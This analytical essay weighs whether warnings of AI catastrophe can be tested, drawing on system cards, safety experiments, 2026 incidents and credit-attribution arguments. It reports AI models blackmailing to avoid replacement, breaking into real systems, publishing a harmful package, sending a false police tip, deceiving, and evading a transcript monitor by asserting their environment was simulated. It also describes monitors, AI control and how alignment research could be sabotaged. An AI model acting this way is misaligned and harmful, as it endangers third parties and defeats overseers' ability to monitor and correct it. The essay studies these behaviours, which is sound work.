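The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn has claimed that arguments for doom cannot be falsified, meaning that no observation would count against them. For example, if an AI misbehaves, people who warn of doom can say that this is the danger they predicted, and if it behaves well, they can say that it is hiding its intentions until it is strong enough to act. Anyone who counts both results as support can't claim support from either, because evidence favors a view only if the opposite result would have counted against it.

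One reply is that some real dangers are hard to test safely. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that nobody should run the direct experiment unless they are already confident it is harmless. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk. They take no position on whether the danger is real, but ask whether theory could answer the questions that experiments can't.

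One argument is that almost any goal, pursued with unlimited power, would lead to human extinction. It has four steps. First, people can't specify exactly what they value. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources. Third, if it took enough of the world apart, humans would die, since they depend on it. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI could get around any restrictions, for example by manipulating people, copying itself or dismantling whatever was holding it back.

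A mathematical model or simulation can test this argument only if it includes every feature the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves, which no model with a stationary Moon can settle. For AI, the model must contain people whose welfare isn't just a label, a world that the AI can take apart, and restrictions that are themselves part of that world. It must also be simple enough for experts to prove what the AI's best strategy would be. Each added feature makes that proof harder, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current science might be unable to detect the danger even if it exists.

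This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an untestable danger must be imaginary. It doesn't help warners who are confident of doom, because if scientists can't currently see the danger, those warners can't see it clearly either. It also covers only the most extreme claim. Warners make many smaller claims that researchers can test at much lower risk, such as those about whether AI systems seek power, resist correction or conceal what they are doing.

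Both sides in the adversarial collaboration named developments that would change their estimates. If most experts who had studied the problem carefully agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median warner's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%. However, the warners thought such agreement only 5% likely and wanted to choose the experts themselves. If AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events, the skeptics' median would rise only from 0.1% to 1.3%, so a warner might fairly ask what evidence would raise it to 10%.

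Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued over who has the burden of proof. One suggested that people who warn about AI rely on long chains of reasoning because they are predicting a break with history, while skeptics need only point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. Another agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgment. Both points have some force. History gives skeptics a reasonable starting point but little information about what machines smarter than people would do.

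### Betting on the end of the world

People often settle disputes about the future by betting, which at least discourages them from claiming more confidence than they have. But someone who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction can only lose money, because if they are right, neither side will be alive to pay or collect.

In bets on whether AI will end the world, the skeptic usually pays first so that the other side can use the money before the predicted catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

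In practice this bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which limits what it can reveal. Someone who borrows from a bank also has to repay only if the world survives, so a warner who can get a lower rate elsewhere has no financial reason to accept the bet, however likely they think doom is. Moderate warnings are also hard to detect this way, because a 10% chance of doom within ten years justifies only about one extra percentage point of interest a year, and people borrow at different rates for many other reasons. The skeptic also has to trust that someone who expected the world to end has kept enough money to repay the loan.

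Bets on cruxes avoid these problems because everyone expects to be around to settle them. The invented warner gave their question a 50% chance of a "yes", and the skeptic gave it 10%. Suppose the skeptic agrees to pay the warner $70 for a "yes", and the warner agrees to pay the skeptic $30 for a "no". One of them will be paid either way, and each expects to gain $20 on average.

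## Evidence on what AI would do with fewer precautions

To judge why a transition was quiet, people need to know what would have happened with fewer precautions, which nobody will see. In the invented example, people who take precautions can test H's estimate of a 20% risk with precautions, but not its estimate of an 80% risk without them.

Evidence about the 80% has to be indirect. Researchers can compare versions of one model with more and less safety training, compare careful developers with careless ones, add a precaution and measure the change, or study accidents in which some of the usual protection was missing. All of these give early hints about how systems with few safeguards behave. Predictions about that behavior were the most informative ones that both sides could commit to in advance.

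### One model with more and less safety training

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In simulated offices, Opus 4 sometimes used blackmail when it faced replacement, and The Jerusalem Post reported this and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company has since removed the behavior completely from newer models. The 2026 card for Mythos Preview reported a smaller improvement in destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, puts their rate at 18–25% in one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6.

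These figures compare a model with its predecessors, and successive models differ in much more than their safety training. The newer model is usually more capable, has learned from different data, and may be better at noticing that it is being tested. A fair comparison would change only the safety training. Companies rarely publish such a comparison, but Anthropic did in September 2026, while investigating why a later model, Mythos 5, had attacked real computer systems during a test.

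Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks with no legitimate solution, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was also discouraged from asking needless questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

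It later ran a cleaner experiment. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. They then measured "biased reasoning", in which a model finds reasons to ignore a rule or warning sign that would keep it from its goal. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy trained on the broader set about 2.8.

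Mythos 5 therefore got a little under half of the improvement without the extra tasks. That gives skeptics some support, because training not aimed at this fault still reduced it. But the rest of the improvement required tasks written for that purpose. The experiment used only 12 simulated scenarios, and even the released version had received plenty of other safety training, so 4.1 isn't the score of a model trained without precautions.

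The choice between the two versions also bears on whether commercial habits would be enough to keep AI safe. Usability, the commercial consideration, favored the worse-behaved model, and Anthropic's own tests failed to show how much worse it was. A skeptic could reply that the company corrected the mistake within months of a public embarrassment, which is how product safety normally improves, but that argument holds only as long as the mistakes are survivable.

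Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in flawed settings that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight released models never did. This roughly shows what a very careless developer might produce, though a real one would reward cheating by accident, and probably less often.

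None of these models shows what AI would be like in a world that had never worried about it. Anthropic believes the blackmail originally came from online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, people's fears about AI, perhaps including the writing of those who warned about it, helped cause some of the misbehavior that safety training then had to remove. If nobody had warned about AI, there would have been less safety training, but also less of that text.

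### Careful and careless developers

If precautions matter, models from careful companies should behave better than models from careless ones, but the public record doesn't clearly show this. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6, when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, was "more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants" than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers. Other companies' models had behaved similarly in the blackmail tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the same month that their models had broken into real systems.

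This comparison can't show that Anthropic's precautions achieve nothing, because the models differed in other ways too. The models that did better than Opus 4.6 were older, and a more capable model may be better at deceiving people. Companies also have different users, and a model that works alone for ten hours on a client's servers has many more opportunities to do damage than one that helps with homework, even if both have the same tendencies.

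Developers also differ in how hard they look for incidents. Anthropic found its first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. A fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. A company that kept no transcripts would have had no incidents to report, so a simple count would make it look like the safest developer.

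Outside testers could deal with most of these problems by giving equally capable models the same tasks with the same protection. They still wouldn't have an untreated group, because every developer benefits from other developers' precautions. Researchers publish their safety techniques, and staff take them from one company to another. Anthropic has released a version of its auditing tool, Petri, for anyone to use. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), which can transfer some of the stronger models' restraint along with their skill.

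The least careful developer is therefore in much the same position as the countries that did little about Y2K but installed other people's patches. If its models behave well, the danger may have been small, or the developer may have borrowed enough safety from its rivals. Bad behavior would be more informative, since it would have happened in spite of the borrowed help. (The developer could have copied the fault too, so even this evidence isn't clean.)

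### Experiments that add a precaution

Experiments avoid most of this confusion by changing only one thing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as safety researchers. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and paired each with a small open model for the agents to repair.

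Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score combined several public benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden to check whether any improvement was real. They also rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

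For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also checked selected methods with Petri, which simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and gives lower scores to safer models. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7. The score for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

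The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans attempted. The human ideas came from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours on each one. But the comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Both sides can use these results. The failures were real and persisted until someone worked to remove them. But removing them was cheap. A full run cost less than $1,000 in model usage, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the computers that did the training. A skeptic can fairly say that any company with a product to sell would spend that much without warnings of catastrophe. The results may also understate the overall effect of safety training, because the starting models had already received some training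 in how to respond. Google, for example, had trained its Gemma model to follow instructions.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early copy of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and only 2,400 examples, the copy scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scored 72%. If those ten failures were the whole problem, most of Anthropic's safety training would seem to add little.

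Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are not the whole problem. Their method needs a failure that someone has already identified and can measure. Even then, the measurement can mislead. When they let agents train against one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two others, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%, so the model had learned to pass one test and was no safer in general. Anyone who looked only at the first benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the precaution worked.

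Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Much alignment research consists of vague tasks with no benchmark, and AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. If nothing went wrong afterwards, they would credit their safety work when they had only been lucky.

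*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a weakness that appears when several agents work together. The researchers asked agents for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs.

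The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two least capable models.

They then added precautions to the teams. Having the programmers review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Even reviews that looked specifically for safety problems didn't help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. Teams with both did about as well as single agents.

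In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it if they found that it would miss sick patients, because the fault lay outside their assigned part. This seems to explain most of the gap between single agents and teams, which averaged 24 points across the models but fell to 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation held up less well on a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

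Standard code review failed and a measure designed for the problem succeeded, which may favor safety work over ordinary precautions. But a skeptic could call that measure ordinary too, because engineering firms have long put someone in charge of safety for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. The experiment used only Claude models. It also used the single agent's behavior as its standard, so a team that meets the standard is only as safe as one agent would have been.

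### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's security tests produced the closest thing to an unplanned experiment in removing precautions. Testers tell a model to break into a fictional company's system, so they turn off the filters that stop released models from helping with hacking. The models still had their safety training. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real organizations.

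Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, and the September report added the fourth. In October the company described a milder group of unintended actions, including a false tip to the police. The cases differ in what kept the harm small:

| Model | What it did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software library and entered a security company's live database | Mainly routine checking. The library removed the package within an hour, and the 15 machines that installed it apparently all belonged to firms that scan new packages |
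| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied user records and deleted an account | Chance. The company's system stopped responding |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an outside organization's system | Mainly chance. The model recognized that the system was real and stopped, but rarely did so in replays |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | A routine limit. The session used up its computing allowance |
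| Haiku 4.5 | Sent police an invented tip about an unsolved killing | Routine checking. The police marked the tip as spam |

No purpose-built AI safeguard stopped any of the four break-ins, but the most relevant ones were switched off. Anthropic later ran the three July transcripts through them and found that its hacking filters would have blocked all three attacks. Another safeguard, which checks each action an agent proposes, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. These attacks would therefore probably have failed in ordinary use.

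A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes live monitors that Anthropic has since added, which reliably catch such behavior. Because Anthropic built them after the attacks, their success on the same transcripts is weaker evidence that they would catch behavior no one has anticipated.

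The research model's case makes it possible to estimate how lucky the escape was. Historians of near misses can almost never do this, because events such as Stanislav Petrov's shift can't be replayed. The model stopped immediately when it noticed that its target was real. Anthropic replayed the session many times from the point where the model had backed away, and it backed away again in only about 5.5% of the replays. This suggests that the good ending was unlikely, though someone who read only the transcript might credit safety training. The figure is rough because another AI had to simulate the outside system's responses.

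The October cases were less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models exploiting a basic software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting a form they should have left alone. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

The form was a false homicide tip that Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and buying things but didn't mention forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting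 the tip "unacceptable". Their own filtering had already dealt with the tip by the time Anthropic told them about it. Together with the break-in that went unnoticed from January to August, the delay is a reason not to conclude much from a few months without reported incidents.

Some security experts think the incidents are weak evidence about AI. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called OpenAI's breach more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and thought the lesson of Anthropic's was the same, that three-decade-old security basics still decide the outcome. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, objected that the attacks happened only because testers had asked the models to hack something. It also asked whether the disclosures were partly marketing.

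Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins. But poor isolation doesn't explain why some models behaved much worse than others in the same circumstances. When the company simulated a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The test was designed to provoke such actions, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. In every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so it is hard to know what it would have done in a real one.

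The incidents therefore support skeptics who trust ordinary institutions, but they count against skeptics who expect capable AI to be considerate without much effort. A software library, a spam filter and a usage limit, none of them built to prevent AI catastrophe, did more to limit the harm than any safeguard designed for that purpose. Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models misbehaved, although METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins independently.

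Incidents also lead developers to change their precautions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had temporarily halted some training and security tests, and that OpenAI had also paused some work. If 2027 is calmer, people will disagree about whether the models were never very dangerous or whether the scares of 2026 made their developers careful.

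### Alignment by default

Some researchers expect "alignment by default", meaning that AI will want roughly what people want without a breakthrough or an emergency program. They argue that models learn a detailed idea of good conduct from human writing. They also argue that the problem never has to be solved all at once, because companies can learn from each failure and each generation of AI can help check the next, which is only slightly more capable.

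The usual reply is that checking works today because people can still recognize bad behavior. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its own goals or secretly sabotage the research meant to catch it. Optimists answer that such sabotage would have to survive repeated cross-checks by people and other models, over many steps, without leaving traces, which might be difficult even for a skilled saboteur. But even if developers detected that a model was misaligned, they might have no good way to correct it.

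The two sides often mean different things by "default". It could mean that nobody makes any effort, that companies do whatever helps them sell products, or that hundreds of specialists keep working on alignment as they do now. Many optimists mean the last of these, and can accept that things would go badly if all those specialists quit. They claim that present methods and effort are enough.

If these specialists are right, the transition will be quiet, and safety work will be a large part of the reason. This would count against warners who called the current effort hopelessly inadequate, but it would not show that the risk would have been small without safety work. The specialists use "default" to mean that their work continues, so a skeptic who cites alignment by default as proof that nobody needed to worry is wrongly taking it to mean no work at all.

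Evidence for the commercial meaning is mixed. Mythos 5 improved somewhat without the extra alignment tasks, and any company could afford the fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found. But Anthropic, which employs many people who worry about AI catastrophe, still released the less aligned version because people preferred using it. A company without those people might not have had a more aligned version to choose, or looked for the reason afterwards.

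### From today's systems to far more capable ones

Almost all this evidence comes from AI that was not capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic argued in a pilot risk report that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. If that was correct, removing their safety training would have led to worse products and some unpleasant incidents, but not a catastrophe. These models' failures matter to the larger dispute only if they would persist in systems that could do much more harm.

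The evidence shows no simple trend across models. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the most capable model they tested had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task. Anthropic's tests for biased reasoning show lower scores in its newest models than in its 2025 models, though Mythos 5 was a setback. These results suggest that bad behavior doesn't automatically increase with capability, and that developers' training choices matter a good deal. They also mean that a developer can't safely assume the next model will behave at least as well as the last.

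Skeptics can argue that many of the failures were mistakes that a cleverer system wouldn't make. Opus 4.7 confused two companies with similar names, and the early Opus 4.6 looked for other ways to finish an impossible task after trying and failing to abandon it. Better judgment would have prevented both. The Mythos 5 case is harder to explain this way. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from its session one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the session itself, the model clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. The model could tell that the internet was real but mostly didn't use that ability, so more ability might not have helped.

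As AI systems become more capable, good test results will matter more, but they could also become harder to trust. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test. The most alarming rates in these studies come from simulations that some models recognized as simulations.

How much today's failures should change an undecided observer's mind depends on what each side expected. In the invented example, bad behavior by lightly safeguarded systems with the power to do great harm was strong evidence against L. But believers in L never said that the AI of 2026 would be reliable, and some said it would not be. If serious misbehavior at this stage was 60% likely under L and 80% likely under H, seeing it lowers the probability of L only from 50% to 43%.

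## Dividing the credit and the blame

Even if investigators showed that precautions had prevented a catastrophe, they would still have to work out whose precautions did it. Neither finding would establish who had reasoned well beforehand, since a reckless pundit may have called for the right safeguard and a careful skeptic may have misjudged a real danger. People arguing about a quiet transition will tend to treat these three questions as one.

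An observer who began undecided between L and H can say only that there is a 34% chance that precautions prevented a catastrophe, a 55% chance that the risk was small, and an 11% chance that luck prevented one.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out, even when the result adds nothing to what the rater already knew about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, though 8% of patients died from the operation. The students knew these odds, which were the same whether the man lived or died. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they gave the decision an average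 of 0.85 if he lived and −0.05 if he died.

Another experiment used a fair roulette wheel, so people had no reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew something extra, as they might have with the doctor. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of winning $300. When he gambled, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200, the result of the gamble he turned down still affected the ratings, which were 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

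Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 people said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

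A quiet transition will therefore make skeptics look wiser than they were, while a catastrophe would make them look like fools for the same arguments. The bias can also favor a government that spent heavily on precautions, which will look wise because it got the quiet outcome it wanted.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can treat a bad result as a hint that there were warning signs. This applies to AI companies, whose staff know things about their models that the public doesn't. People can also learn the true odds from a run of similar decisions, but there will be only one transition. Baron and Hershey add that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Australia and the United States barely examined their Y2K spending, and a quiet AI transition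 could easily go unexamined too.

The earlier cases show how reasoning and results can come apart:

| | Conclusion turned out right | Conclusion turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | Ross Anderson, who went through Cambridge University's survey returns before reporting that its Y2K bugs would do little harm | The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, when nobody had tested whether it was dangerous |
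| Bad reasoning | Someone who ignored Y2K because the world had never ended before | Hans Morgenthau, who was sure that nuclear war was coming and that nothing could be done about it |

Anderson and the person who dismissed the problem both turned out to be right about Y2K, so the only way to tell them apart is to read what they wrote beforehand.

### Sharing out the 60 points

In the invented example, precautions cut H's risk from 80% to 20%, a reduction of 60 percentage points. Suppose two groups produced that reduction, safety researchers and companies that are careful for commercial reasons.

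| Who takes precautions | Risk under H | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 0 |
| Safety researchers only | 50% | 30 |
| Companies only | 40% | 40 |
| Both | 20% | 60 |

Counterfactual credit is the difference an actor made, given what everyone else did. Without the safety researchers, the risk would have been 40% instead of 20%, so they get 20 points of credit. Without the companies' caution, it would have been 50%, so the companies get 30. Together they get credit for 50 points of the 60-point reduction, which leaves 10 points unassigned.

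Out of 100 H worlds, 80 would end in catastrophe if nobody took precautions. If no catastrophe needs both groups to stop it, there are 20 that only the safety researchers could prevent, 30 that only the companies could prevent, and 10 that either group could prevent alone. The missing 10 points come from those last 10 worlds, where removing one group changes nothing because the other would still prevent the catastrophe.

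By the same count, only 20 of the 179 quiet worlds in the full example, or 11%, would have had a catastrophe without the safety researchers. For the companies, the figure is 30 worlds, or 17%.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides credit for all 60 points. Each actor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the actors could have joined. Safety researchers remove 30 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their share is 25. Companies remove 40 if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their share is 35.

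Counterfactual credit is the right measure for making decisions. If a government is deciding whether to fund safety research and is certain that companies will be careful, it should expect the research to add 20 points. If it is only 90% sure of the companies, it should expect 21. With two groups, the Shapley value of 25 is the gain it should expect if the companies were as likely to be careful as not. Anyone who tried to maximize their own Shapley value could end up doing useless work. For example, a bystander who joins in while a paramedic is already saving a patient gets a share of the credit but adds nothing and may get in the way.

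The Shapley value suits prizes and praise better than counterfactual credit does, because its shares always add up to the total. Suppose an outside evaluator finds a dangerous flaw that only the company can fix. Neither could have prevented the disaster without the other, so each gets full counterfactual credit for preventing it, which counts the same achievement twice. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

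The Shapley value also helps with blame. If ten companies each release a model that would have done the same damage alone, any one of them can truthfully say that its release made no difference. This resembles the excuse for racing that Jacob Coxon described. Counterfactual blame is zero for every company, which can't be a sensible verdict on the ten together. The Shapley value gives each company a tenth of the blame.

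The method's weakness is that the shares depend on who counts as one actor. Suppose that the companies' caution came from two groups, product testers and insurers, each useless without the other. The method then gives the safety researchers about 26.7 points and the other two groups about 16.7 each. The safety researchers' share has risen although they did the same work, and their counterfactual credit is still 20.

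### When a backup was waiting

Philosophers have struggled for decades with cases where a backup cause would have produced the same effect. The obvious theory is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Hitchcock (2007) gives a standard counterexample in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim dies. If Assassin hadn't poisoned it, Backup would have.

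Hitchcock writes the case as two rules. Backup acts if and only if Assassin doesn't, and Victim dies if either acts. If Assassin doesn't act, Backup does, and Victim dies anyway. So Victim's death doesn't depend on whether Assassin acts, yet most people would say Assassin caused it.

David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1973, conceded in *Causation As Influence* that its simplest version fails in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about these cases led him to propose a fairly radical revision. Hitchcock suspects that our judgments of what caused what reflect several competing considerations rather than a single coherent idea. He also treats prevention as a special case and leaves open whether it is causation at all.

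If he is right, the question of who "really" prevented an AI catastrophe may have no answer. But the narrower questions of who did the work and whether it made a difference do have answers. If a safety team catches a fault that product testing would have caught a week later, the team did the work and deserves thanks, but it didn't affect whether there was a catastrophe. A historian might care more about the first question, and a budget committee should care more about the second.

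The assassin's understudy is certain to act because the story is written that way. Real backups are less reliable, and people who claim that one existed should be able to name it, because "somebody would have noticed" is a much weaker claim. In the case of the harmful package that Mythos 5 published, the firms that routinely scan new software were a plausible backup to the library that removed it, because they were already looking.

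### Would others have acted anyway?

Some of the best arguments that others would have solved AI safety problems without the safety field come from people who work on AI risk. In 2020, Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, summarized four interviews with relative optimists, including himself. He put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra work by longtermists (people who give special weight to the far future). He expected problems to show up in advance and ordinary AI researchers to solve them, because nobody wants to build AI that turns against its makers.

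Adam Gleave, another of the four, also expected AI researchers to solve safety problems eventually, and thought they hadn't started because it seemed too early. The economist Robin Hanson thought it was worth having perhaps a hundred people watch the problem, but that most work done before anyone had a concrete design would be wasted. He also worried that the field's thousands of "fans" would confidently predict doom whatever the researchers said, and that the public would stop listening when it didn't come.

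Paul Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce this to 5%, which he considered an excellent reason to do the work. If we treat his figures as chances of catastrophe, which simplifies them a little, 95 of 100 worlds with the effort avoid catastrophe, and 90 of those would have avoided it anyway. So even if his figures are right and the work is well worth doing, when no catastrophe occurs there is only about a 5% chance that the work made the difference.

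A reader of the newsletter added a complication by supposing that AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war would each be certain to ruin the future if nobody worked on them. The future would then be saved only if all three problems were solved. A team that solved one of them would therefore get counterfactual credit for the whole future if the other two teams also succeeded, and no credit otherwise.

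Another argument for a backup is that governments and the public will notice the danger of AI and care about it, though many stories of AI disaster assume they won't. In 2023, soon after language models became impressive, the White House issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. AI had done very little harm by then. On this view, the models themselves alarmed governments, regulation was coming anyway, and the safety field would do more good by improving the rules than by demanding them.

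Others think humanity could muddle through, with a reasonable chance of keeping control even if the safety field stops growing and has no brilliant new ideas. Companies would still test their models aggressively to avoid lawsuits, and could train some AIs to look for faults in others. Proponents add that most successful human projects look disorganized up close, and that imperfect safeguards still prevent some failures. This argument supports skeptics who trust ordinary precautions, but it also implies that small improvements matter, because extra effort can change an outcome that could go either way.

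All three arguments depend on AI progressing gradually enough for people to react. Shah said he would put the chance of doom at about 70% if progress came in a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of the figure. AI has since begun to speed up its own development, so gradual progress is a less safe assumption than it was in 2020.

The arguments also treat "others" as independent of the people who gave the warning, but often they weren't. The 2023 statement on extinction came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded to reduce such risks. Films such as *The Terminator* might have prepared the public just as well, but they wouldn't have supplied people to draft policies or staff a government's testing institute. If the warnings helped make ordinary researchers and officials ready to act, they can't be counted as a backup for the warnings.

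### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, is a good test of these claims because both sides can point to existing work. Doubters say companies would have paid for it anyway, since customers don't want a product nobody can explain. Defenders reply that Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and more or less founded the field, was already taking the dangers of AI seriously when few companies had any reason to. He later co-founded Anthropic. Starting research years earlier also has value, even if somebody would eventually have done it.

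If customer demand were the main cause of interpretability research, the companies with the most customers should do the most of it. But in a rough count of citations to recent papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are ahead of OpenAI, and everyone else is far behind. This favors the defenders of safety work, because all of these companies face commercial pressure, but their concern about catastrophe varies. The evidence isn't strong, since citations depend on where a company publishes and rich laboratories do more research of every kind.

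It is harder to say whether the research has reduced the danger. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But one of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool and found the objective by searching the training data. That alternative would work only if the training data contained clues and the investigators could see it.

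The commercial explanation is weaker for some other safety work, such as AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. AI control aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Companies have good reason to fix obvious mistakes, because customers complain about them. They have much less reason to prepare for a model that hides its intentions well, because no customer will notice until it acts.

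The evidence so far suggests that the safety field led to some research being done earlier, and probably to more being done overall. It doesn't show that any of this research prevented a catastrophe. Defenders of the field can fairly answer that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause one, so there has been no catastrophe to prevent.

### What to subtract

A full account has to include the harm that safety efforts did. The most serious charge is that people worried about AI helped start the race they feared. They introduced some of DeepMind's founders to one another, encouraged the founding of OpenAI, and persuaded future leaders of the industry that AI would be the most important technology in history. They also helped develop training from human feedback, which made chatbots useful enough to sell.

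In the invented example, safety researchers get credit for 20 points because the risk without them would have been 40%. That assumes the rest of the world would have been the same. If the race would instead have begun later without them, giving companies longer to learn caution, the risk might have been only 25%, and their credit would fall to 5 points. If it would have been 15%, their net effect was to raise the risk by 5 points, even though every safeguard they built worked.

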